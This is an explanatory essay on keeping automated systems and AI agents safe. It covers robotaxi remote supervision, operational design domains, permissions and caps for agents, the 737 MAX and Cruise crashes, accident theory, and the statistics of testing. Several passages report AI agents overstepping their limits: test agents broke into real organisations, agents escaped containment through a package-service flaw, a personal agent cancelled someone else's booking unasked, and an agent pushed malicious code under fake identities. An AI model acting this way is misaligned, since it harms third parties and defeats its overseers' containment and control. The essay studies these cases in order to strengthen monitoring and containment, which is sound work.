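Now a blackout makes each car ask every half hour. Requests jump to 2,000 an hour, and the backlog starts to grow by 1,700 an hour. It can't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting does not ask anything new. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving produce only as many requests as the staff can answer:

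cars still driving = answers per hour × hours between requests = 300 × 0.5 = 150

The other 850 cars then wait about 2 hours and 50 minutes each. More than 500 cars are stuck within the first half hour.

The same formula gives the effect of various remedies once the backlog has levelled off.

| Change | Cars still driving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 850 | 2 h 50 min |
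| Cars ask half as often | 300 | 700 | 2 h 20 min |
| Twice as many staff | 300 | 700 | 1 h 10 min |
| Both | 600 | 400 | 40 min |
| Cars ask a tenth as often | Nearly all | Few | Short |

Doubling the staff would still leave most of the fleet stuck. To answer every request as it came in, the company would need nearly seven times its normal staff within minutes. Cutting the requests to a tenth, or 200 an hour, would let the existing staff handle them.

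Real queues can behave worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith notes that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately could answer a blocked car's request before that of the car blocking it. Smith also suspects that poor sorting and assignment of requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

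Outsiders cannot make this calculation for real fleets. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that it asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and that all seven refused to answer.

### What would make supervision more dependable

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there don't have to send requests about dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a product director described this change to the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026. The company also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner.

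The example suggests that this is the right priority, but the remedy only addresses blackouts. An earthquake, a wildfire or something nobody has anticipated could produce a surge of different questions. An alert on the total number of waiting requests would cover those cases too. Removing the confirmations also means that if the cars sometimes misjudge a dark intersection, more of them will now do so without a person checking first.

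Extra staff can help with a surge that the company expects. Cummings, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also think operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. That makes sense, because a procedure that works for 100 cars can fail with 1,000. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced standards for remote staff and a requirement to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The rules also let the department limit fleet sizes when public safety requires it. The 30-second limit should prevent another 53-minute wait on the hotline, but it does not guarantee that remote staff will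 respond to a stranded car.

If a system can safely wait, its designers can slow it to a pace that reviewers can match. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even when that is less efficient. For example, a company could stop its coding agents from submitting more work whenever 20 changes are waiting for review. The reviewer would then have 5 minutes for each change instead of 30 seconds, but the agents would produce 96 changes a day instead of 960. Most companies would probably reserve careful review for actions that are hard to undo.

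Training can maintain operators' skills. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. They need a realistic simulator to learn fast and accurate reactions, but a very simple one can teach them how the process generally behaves. Because simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She also thinks it is inconsistent to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves.

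Employers could also insert faults into real work, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs a week, of which one is faulty. Adding 20 known faults, and removing them before they can do harm, raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.1% to about 2%. If the reviewer misses 5 of the 20, the employer learns that the reviewer probably misses far too many faults to be relied on. Bainbridge objects to artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators will stop trusting it. In an experiment she mentions, people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work and overall performance fell. Telling reviewers that some faults are tests might reduce this problem. The test would still probably underestimate how often reviewers miss real faults, as it did for the judge in Mohammadi's support-desk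 experiment.

The most robust measure is a safe action that doesn't depend on a human response. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She thinks failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a system without one shouldn't be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The Tempe car didn't meet this standard, because its designers relied on a person to respond in the last second.

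When a car is waiting for an answer from remote staff, the safe action is usually to pull over out of the traffic. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often do this when they cannot reach remote staff in time. Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopping state should exclude pausing in an active lane. In the queue example, this rule would not get answers to the cars any sooner, but the 850 waiting cars would be at the kerb, where far fewer of them would block an ambulance. The rule only works if a car can find a space and reach it without help, which is hard in the middle of a gridlocked intersection. The car therefore has to decide before it enters the intersection, while it can still pull over, which makes the rule a form of safety envelope with the kerb as the fallback.

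For software agents, the equivalent of a car pulling over to the kerb is a time limit on every request for approval. If nobody answers within an hour, the agent cancels the action and saves its work, never treating silence as consent. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the crew of Air France 447 had to work out what was happening while still in flight.

A company can also reduce, before trouble arrives, the number of systems that might need help. Waymo tracked a storm in advance and cut its fleet before the storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo then paused the service at around 11 am. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still could not get through the flooded streets and caused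 traffic jams.

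## Restricting where a system operates and what it can do

Developers can limit a system in advance by restricting the conditions in which it runs or what it is able to do. Neither restriction requires them to foresee a particular failure. When Waymo cut its fleet ahead of the November storm, for example, it reduced how many cars would encounter floodwater without having to predict how they would fail in it. But both restrictions work only if the system stays within them.

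### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the stated conditions under which its developers designed it, and allow it, to operate. For a driverless taxi, the domain might include certain streets and freeways in one city, at any hour, in any weather except snow and dense fog.

A car that cannot continue its trip within the domain has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely. SAE International, the standards body whose definitions the car industry uses, expects a driverless car to do this by itself. A less automated car may prompt its driver to take over. The San Francisco blackout showed that where a car stops matters, so a minimal risk condition needs as much checking as any other fallback.

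Another standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that road vehicles cause even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. The standard divides the situations a car may meet into four groups, with a different task for engineers in each.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them | Change the design, or exclude them from the domain |
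| Unknown | Nothing urgent, since they do no harm | Search for them by testing in varied conditions |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing turns unknown situations into known ones, and a better design turns unsafe situations into safe ones. Model B's failures in the opening example come from the unknown, unsafe group, where engineers have nothing specific to fix. Restricting the system to a smaller domain helps even with these failures. A taxi company that stays off freeways avoids every hazard that exists only on freeways, including the ones nobody has thought of, but it is still exposed to undiscovered hazards on the streets it uses.

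### A car has to recognise that it has left its domain

Suppose a car fails once in a million kilometres inside its domain and once in 10 kilometres outside it. If it leaves the domain without noticing for 1 kilometre in every 100,000, it will drive 10 kilometres outside the domain in a million and fail about once there, which doubles its total failures.

Some boundaries are easy to check. A self-driving car can compare its position with a map to see whether it is on a permitted road. But it has to interpret sensor data to judge whether fog is too dense or a lane is closed, and it may be least able to do that in the conditions the boundary is meant to exclude.

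Waymo had this problem in April and May 2026, when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases. In six, all in Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

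Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better detection would help with the first cause but not the second, because a car can recognise a boundary and still cross it if its software weighs the boundary against other goals. An absolute rule against crossing the boundary would also be dangerous, since driving between the cones might be the best way to avoid a skidding lorry. The car therefore also needs a safe response if it ends up on the wrong side.

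Waymo's updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing the car is probably the most robust part of the update, because the software doesn't have to be certain that the car is in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters one. Knowing about a closure in advance doesn't depend on the car's cameras, but it can't cover a lane that a crew closes without notice.

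Repairing such a boundary one failure at a time is hard, as the order of events shows. After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. The Bay Area cases followed in May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the root causes. Keeping cars off freeways was a cruder limit but a more dependable one, because it requires only a map. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and Barmann reported on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

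congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act* summarises a US Senate bill that would make manufacturers publish each system's operational design domain and ensure that the system stays inside it. Publication would let outsiders check what a company has promised. It would not help a car to recognise a closed lane.

### The declared domain in Europe's aviation proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026) says its approach requires evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define this domain for each system and show that the training and testing data represent it accurately. The domain therefore limits where the system may operate and sets the standard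 for judging its data.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, an earlier document that the rules build on, describes the domain at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers the machine-learning part in more detail. For a system that finds the runway during a landing, the operational domain might specify the angle of approach and the weather, and the operational design domain might add the brightness and contrast of the camera image.

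The two levels may not match. An aircraft can be on a permitted approach in permitted weather while glare from a wet runway produces an image unlike any in the training data. Dario and colleagues also point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions a system will meet, which makes it hard to write a complete domain. Even with a complete list, testing all the combinations is usually impossible, since ten conditions with ten ranges each give 10 billion combinations.

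The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its domain, or invent an answer without telling the user. EASA says its proposal addresses how systems behave on data from outside the domain. The proposal would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The earlier guidance excludes machine learning from the two most critical classes of aircraft component. Unlike a limit on glare, these restrictions don't require the system to detect anything during a flight.

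None of this is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance that extends to systems whose human user is remote or absent. Such a system would have to recognise the limits of its domain without a pilot on board to notice problems.

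### Limiting what an agent can do

A software agent can do harm without moving, so its developers mostly limit what it can do. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that reliability depends above all on how developers put the system together. His example agent diagnoses faults in a fleet of driverless service vehicles. It can read sensor data, run simulations and send a few reversible commands within fixed limits. If a battery overheats, the agent simulates what will happen next. When the predicted risk is too high, the system reduces the vehicle's power and alerts a person. If any check fails, it sends no command and passes the case to a person.

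The same limits can apply to a coding agent at an online shop with 200,000 customers. The agent maintains the shop's software and corrects errors in its customer database, such as badly formatted addresses.

The first step is to limit the agent's permissions. The shop gives the agent an account that can read and change addresses but cannot delete customers or see payment details, whatever goes wrong inside the model. Permissions only work if the software enforces them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a personal agent whose user asked whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The user had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

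A cap limits total changes or spending over a set period. The shop might let the agent change 1,000 records and spend $200 on cloud computing each day, so that a faulty program that keeps renting computers overnight costs no more than $200. The cap has to apply to all the shop's agents together, because if 100 copies of the agent each have their own cap of 1,000 records, one shared fault could corrupt half the database in a day.

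The shop can make many changes reversible. Its database can keep the old version of each record for 30 days, so that staff can restore an address the agent got wrong. Nowaczyk also recommends treating a group of related changes as a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, so that staff who stop the agent halfway through don't have to sort out a half-finished change. He also recommends designing commands so that repeating one has no further effect. An agent that retries a refund after a lost connection then doesn't pay the customer twice. Restoring a record doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, and a parcel may already have gone to the wrong address. The shop could hold the agent's emails and shipping orders for an hour so that staff have time to correct them.

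Backups can repair damage that the agent's own undo function cannot. If the shop backs up its data every night, it loses at most a day of orders. But if it keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices a fault for 40 days, every remaining backup contains the fault.

A test copy lets the agent make mistakes where they do no harm. The agent works on a duplicate of the shop's software with invented customers, and staff apply its changes to the real shop only after tests. The invented customers may lack the oddities of real ones, such as having only a single name. The copy may also still be connected to real systems. If its settings contain the address of the real email server, a test message to "all customers" will reach all the real customers.

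Gradual release catches some faults that the test copy misses. The shop applies each change to 1% of its customers, waits, and then extends it to the rest. If a change breaks the accounts of 1 customer in 1,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the first 2,000 customers has the problem. On average, the fault affects 2 customers at this stage, compared with 200 in a full release. A fault that affects 1 customer in 50,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing at this stage, and a fault in the monthly bills will not appear if the shop waits only a day. The agent's powers can also grow in stages. Nowaczyk suggests starting an agent with imitation tools, simulators or read-only access.

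### How much damage an agent can do before it stops

If a monitor notices that an agent is misbehaving, the agent still keeps acting until somebody or something stops it:

actions before a stop = action rate × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose the shop's agent takes 10 actions a minute, a monitor detects the problem after 10 minutes, and the agent stops within 35 seconds of the order. The agent would take up to about 106 actions before stopping (10 × (10 + 35/60)).

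| Change | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|
| None | 106 |
| Stop within 5 seconds instead of 35 | 101 |
| Detect after 1 minute instead of 10 | 16 |
| Take 2 actions a minute instead of 10 | 21 |

Stopping the agent faster makes little difference here, because nearly all the time before the agent is stopped is spent detecting the problem. Slowing the agent down works almost as well as detecting the problem ten times sooner, and it doesn't require a better monitor.

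To turn actions into damage, the shop also needs a limit on each action:

damage before a stop ≤ number of actions × greatest damage per action

If each action can change at most 5 records and the monitor detects the failure within 10 minutes, the agent spoils no more than 530 of the 200,000 records, whatever it is doing wrong. If the monitor never detects the failure, the daily cap stops the agent after 20 minutes and 1,000 records.

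The bound does not help when a single action can be catastrophic. One command can delete the whole database, and one upload can publish every customer's address, so a monitor that checks only completed actions is too late even if it reacts instantly. A tested backup can restore the database, but only permissions can protect the addresses, for instance by letting the agent read only a few records at a time and send nothing outside the company.

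Stopping an agent may also leave its work running. If the agent has scheduled a program to delete old accounts at midnight, the program will still run unless it is cancelled too.

### Test environments that were connected to the real world

Several incidents in 2026 began because people wrongly assumed that a restriction was in place. Lu and Bengio describe cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into simulated systems and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into those of three organisations, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) includes a fourth case.

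Without the boundary, the only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement, which was inconsistent. One older model recognised that its target was probably real and continued anyway, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not limit what it can do, and when the statement was false, it made the models more dangerous by giving them a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

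The people running those tests could easily have found the error by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines before each run. That check would not have been enough in another incident that Lu and Bengio describe, where the boundary had an opening. OpenAI's test agents could use a service that downloaded software packages from the internet. In an attack involving about 700 agents, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the wider internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

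OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised messages between agents and some internet access in late May, but did not understand what they meant. The tests continued until security monitoring prompted a broader investigation on 19 July, about seven weeks later. In the damage formula, detection time must therefore include the time it takes someone to understand a warning well enough to order a stop. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute would take about 700,000 in seven weeks.

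OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also releases models gradually, requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff and another before release.

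The containment tests are the most promising of these measures, because a capable model may find an opening, like the one in the package service, that a simple connection check would miss. But the tests reveal only what the testing models can find and will report, so a clean result from today's model is weaker evidence that a stronger successor would be contained. The 35-second limit is useful, but it starts only when someone orders the stop. In the July incident, a faster stop would have made almost no difference unless someone had ordered it weeks earlier.

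### What tighter limits cost

Every limit also blocks some useful actions. Suppose the shop's agent does 1,000 jobs a month, and 950 of them can be done just as well on a test copy of the database. Taking away its access to the live database would block the other 50 jobs but remove most of the ways it could do serious harm, so the shop should probably do it. If another company bought the same agent to repair its live systems overnight, when no staff are awake, the same limit would block the work the agent was bought to do.

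A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Cars that stay off freeways pass through more intersections and encounter more pedestrians, so a trip on city streets may be no safer than the same trip by freeway. A model trained without access to the live internet can't cause harm there during training, but it may not encounter the changing, partly hostile web until after release. Developers can simulate the web in training, but the simulation will leave out whatever they failed to anticipate.

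Restrictions also make tests less informative. Lu and Bengio report that the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the agents' maximum capabilities. One agent then submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented online identities to support it. A test without internet access would have prevented this, but it would also have given the institute less evidence of how such an agent behaves when it can reach real people.

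In aviation, keeping machine learning out of the most critical components means giving up its possible benefits in the functions where a mistake matters most. Near-term products are more modest. Ryan describes one that helps crews organise information and compare options in the cockpit, while "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Giving up those benefits seems reasonable while nobody can show that the more ambitious systems are safe enough.

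People may bypass limits that interrupt work too often. If the shop's agent has to ask permission for every spelling correction, someone will eventually give it an administrator's password to save time. The shop would do better to match each limit to the worst harm a single action could cause. It could let the agent correct up to 1,000 addresses a day without asking, because staff can restore the old ones, and require a person's approval for any email to all 200,000 customers.

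## Safeguards that cause accidents

A safeguard can do harm even when nobody bypasses it. The harm-rate formula in the opening section includes needless interventions, but treats each as having only a small chance of hurting anyone. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Cruise crash of October 2023, automatic corrections based on false information did severe harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, MCAS helped the aircraft meet the rules on handling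 near a stall and made it handle so much like earlier 737s that their pilots would need no simulator training. Like a safeguard, MCAS had a sensor, a threshold and an automatic intervention, although it was a handling aid and not an emergency system.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a miscalibrated left angle-of-attack sensor, which read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. From take-off, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew reversed the movement with electric switches, which also reset MCAS, so it acted again five seconds later. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports more than 20 such commands in the last six minutes. The captain countered them and held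 the aircraft's altitude, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter them enough. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew apparently used the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft kept pulling nose-down. The flight data suggest that they later turned the electric system back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

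Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond within three seconds, as official guidance allowed. It tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but left out the false stall warning and other alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. Its engineers and test pilots judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution.

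Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated a false activation as "major", a category not severe enough to require a second sensor. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. KNKT notes that Boeing knew of 25 stall-warning activations on 737s in 17 years, or about one in 10 million flight hours, mostly caused by failures of these sensors. A false reading could set off warnings on earlier 737s, and on the MAX it could also push the nose down.

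MCAS also had a great deal of authority over the stabiliser. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after low-speed flight tests. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser to its nose-down maximum of 4.2 degrees, which would have taken seven under the original limit. MCAS switched off an older safeguard that stopped nose-down movement when a pilot pulled back on the column.

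The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), required changes to MCAS before letting the aircraft fly again. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The first change would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. The other two limit the harm if both sensors are wrong. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, the aircraft's safety not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

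### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

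The pull-over was a safety feature. After a collision, Cruise's software made the car either stay still or move out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where and how hard. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before impact, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore misclassified the crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

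A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without that check. Unlike the pull-over, which depended on a correct diagnosis of the crash, the wheel check worked without identifying the cause.

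The software was also allowed to move the car without human approval. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

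A car that stops and waits blocks a lane. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for blocking traffic, which Koopman suggests may have influenced the design. In the San Francisco blackout, waiting for remote staff was the problem. But collisions with pedestrians are rare, so staff could normally answer requests about them at once. Although pulling over is a sensible fallback while a car waits for advice, it is dangerous when the car has just hit somebody.

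Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and says updated software would have kept the car still. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault before someone got hurt.

### Perrow's normal accidents

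The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) summarises the two conditions that make a system prone to such accidents. The first is complexity, which means that parts can interact in ways operators do not expect and cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach if a professor is ill. Railways are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

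Perrow thought that redundancy could make matters worse. A backup or safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest, and it may encourage operators to run the system closer to its limits. For example, the designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a loose plate blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues considered AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. Many now do, and in Vaid's experiments one agent's cheating spread to others. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. That would help with rare, important actions, but less with routine ones, which people tend to approve without reading.

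Perrow's argument is weak because "only a matter of time" applies to any system whose risk is not zero. If the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10 each year, there will probably be one within 7 years. If it is 1 in 10,000, reaching the same odds takes about 7,000 years. Perrow gives good reasons to expect surprises, but an engineer can't use them to work out which of these risks a system has. Redundancy also doesn't always add danger. Giving MCAS a second sensor made the software more complex, but it also made one bad reading much less likely to cause a crash.

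### Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson sees accidents as failures of control. She argues that the person or machine controlling a dangerous process needs a safety goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of its current state. An accident can happen when any of these is inadequate, even if no component fails.

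The Cruise crash is close to a pure example of an accident without a component failure. Cruise's consultants found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software followed its rules, but its model of the scene had the pedestrian in the wrong place. On the Lion Air flight a sensor was faulty, but MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The pilots also lacked an accurate model of the aircraft, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

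Leveson applies the same analysis to companies and regulators. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that it was expanding MCAS, but did not update the main safety analysis of the stabiliser. KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, which fits Leveson's view that looking for a single root cause is a mistake.

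This theory is more useful to a designer than Perrow's, because the designer can use it before an accident to check what the safeguard will do if its model is wrong and who could notice in time. But people still have to judge the answers correctly. Boeing's staff discussed repeated MCAS activations and wrongly decided that pilots would cope.

### High-reliability organisations and the airline record

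Perrow also argued that no organisation could manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. Examples included US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

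The researchers found that these organisations could switch between the two ways of working. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. These organisations also encourage people to report their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere, the crew searched the deck until they found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

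Dulac, Marais and Leveson object that some of these systems are safe partly because their designers loosened the coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, and a plane that can't land on an aircraft carrier can usually circle and try again. This is a fair objection to the claim that good habits are enough, but it also shows that designers can change the coupling.

The airline safety record is stronger evidence against the fatalistic idea that adding protection to a complex system is self-defeating. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a co-author estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers added many automatic protections over those decades. Engines, training and weather forecasts also improved,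 so the record does not show how much the protections contributed.

Airlines became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong and regulators could force changes. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. Developers of AI agents can't count on the same improvement if they keep incidents private or replace a model before anyone has learned from its failures.

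### Designing safeguards that do less harm

The online shop from the previous section could easily build a dangerous safeguard, such as a monitor that restores last night's backup whenever it detects signs that the agent has corrupted the customer database. One false alarm at 5 pm would erase a day of orders. If the monitor could only pause the agent and call someone, the same false alarm would cause only a short delay. Once staff have looked at an alarm and restarted the agent, the monitor also should not stop it again on the same evidence.

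The monitor also needs a second source of information. If it counts damaged records only from a log, a fault in the log could look like a damaged database, so the monitor should also count them in the database itself. When the two counts disagree, either could be wrong, so the monitor should take the mildest action that keeps customers safe.

Designers should measure the harm from needless interventions instead of assuming it is small. The NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS, two of which crashed. A realistic test would trigger the safeguard when it isn't needed, with all the alarms that would accompany the real fault, and use ordinary operators who have not been told what will happen. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions, which is the right priority for a system that can take control from a competent pilot.

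Safeguards can also lead people and companies to take fewer other precautions. In a Munich study, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because drivers with the brakes drove less cautiously. Boeing used MCAS to help justify giving pilots less training, but it also relied on those pilots to respond to the software unaided.

A simple calculation shows how much extra risk a safeguard can absorb:

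largest safe increase in exposure = 1 / miss rate

If a monitor misses 10% of an agent's failures, the shop could give the agent ten times as many risky tasks before the total harm returned to its level without the monitor. But if the monitor actually misses 30%, that many tasks would cause three times as much harm as there was without it. The shop should therefore keep a list of the tasks it allows only because of the monitor, and withdraw them if the monitor misses more failures than expected.

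## What testing and operating records can prove

A company can only notice that its monitor misses more failures than expected if it started with a sound estimate of the miss rate. Such estimates come from tests and operating records. A modest test is enough when failures are common, but when they are rare, engineers may see none and must work out how low a failure rate they can infer from a record with no failures.

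### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record supports, statisticians commonly look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the rate is below this limit also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

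One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, so a thousand slight rewordings of one request don't count as a thousand trials.

By the same rule, supporting a claimed failure rate of p takes 3/p trials without a failure. Model A's system in the opening example did harm on 1 task in 100,000, so its developers would need 300,000 tasks completed without harm to support that figure. A popular AI product may handle that many in a day, but checking each one for harm would take much longer.

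In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to fatal crashes. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars kill only a tenth as many people per mile would take ten times as long.

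Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, which means one failure every 10 billion hours on average. If ten copies were tested at once, about as many as most budgets allow, the first failure would take an average of 1 billion hours to appear, or about 114,000 years. Supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take a test three times as long with no failures. Even with 10,000 copies, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

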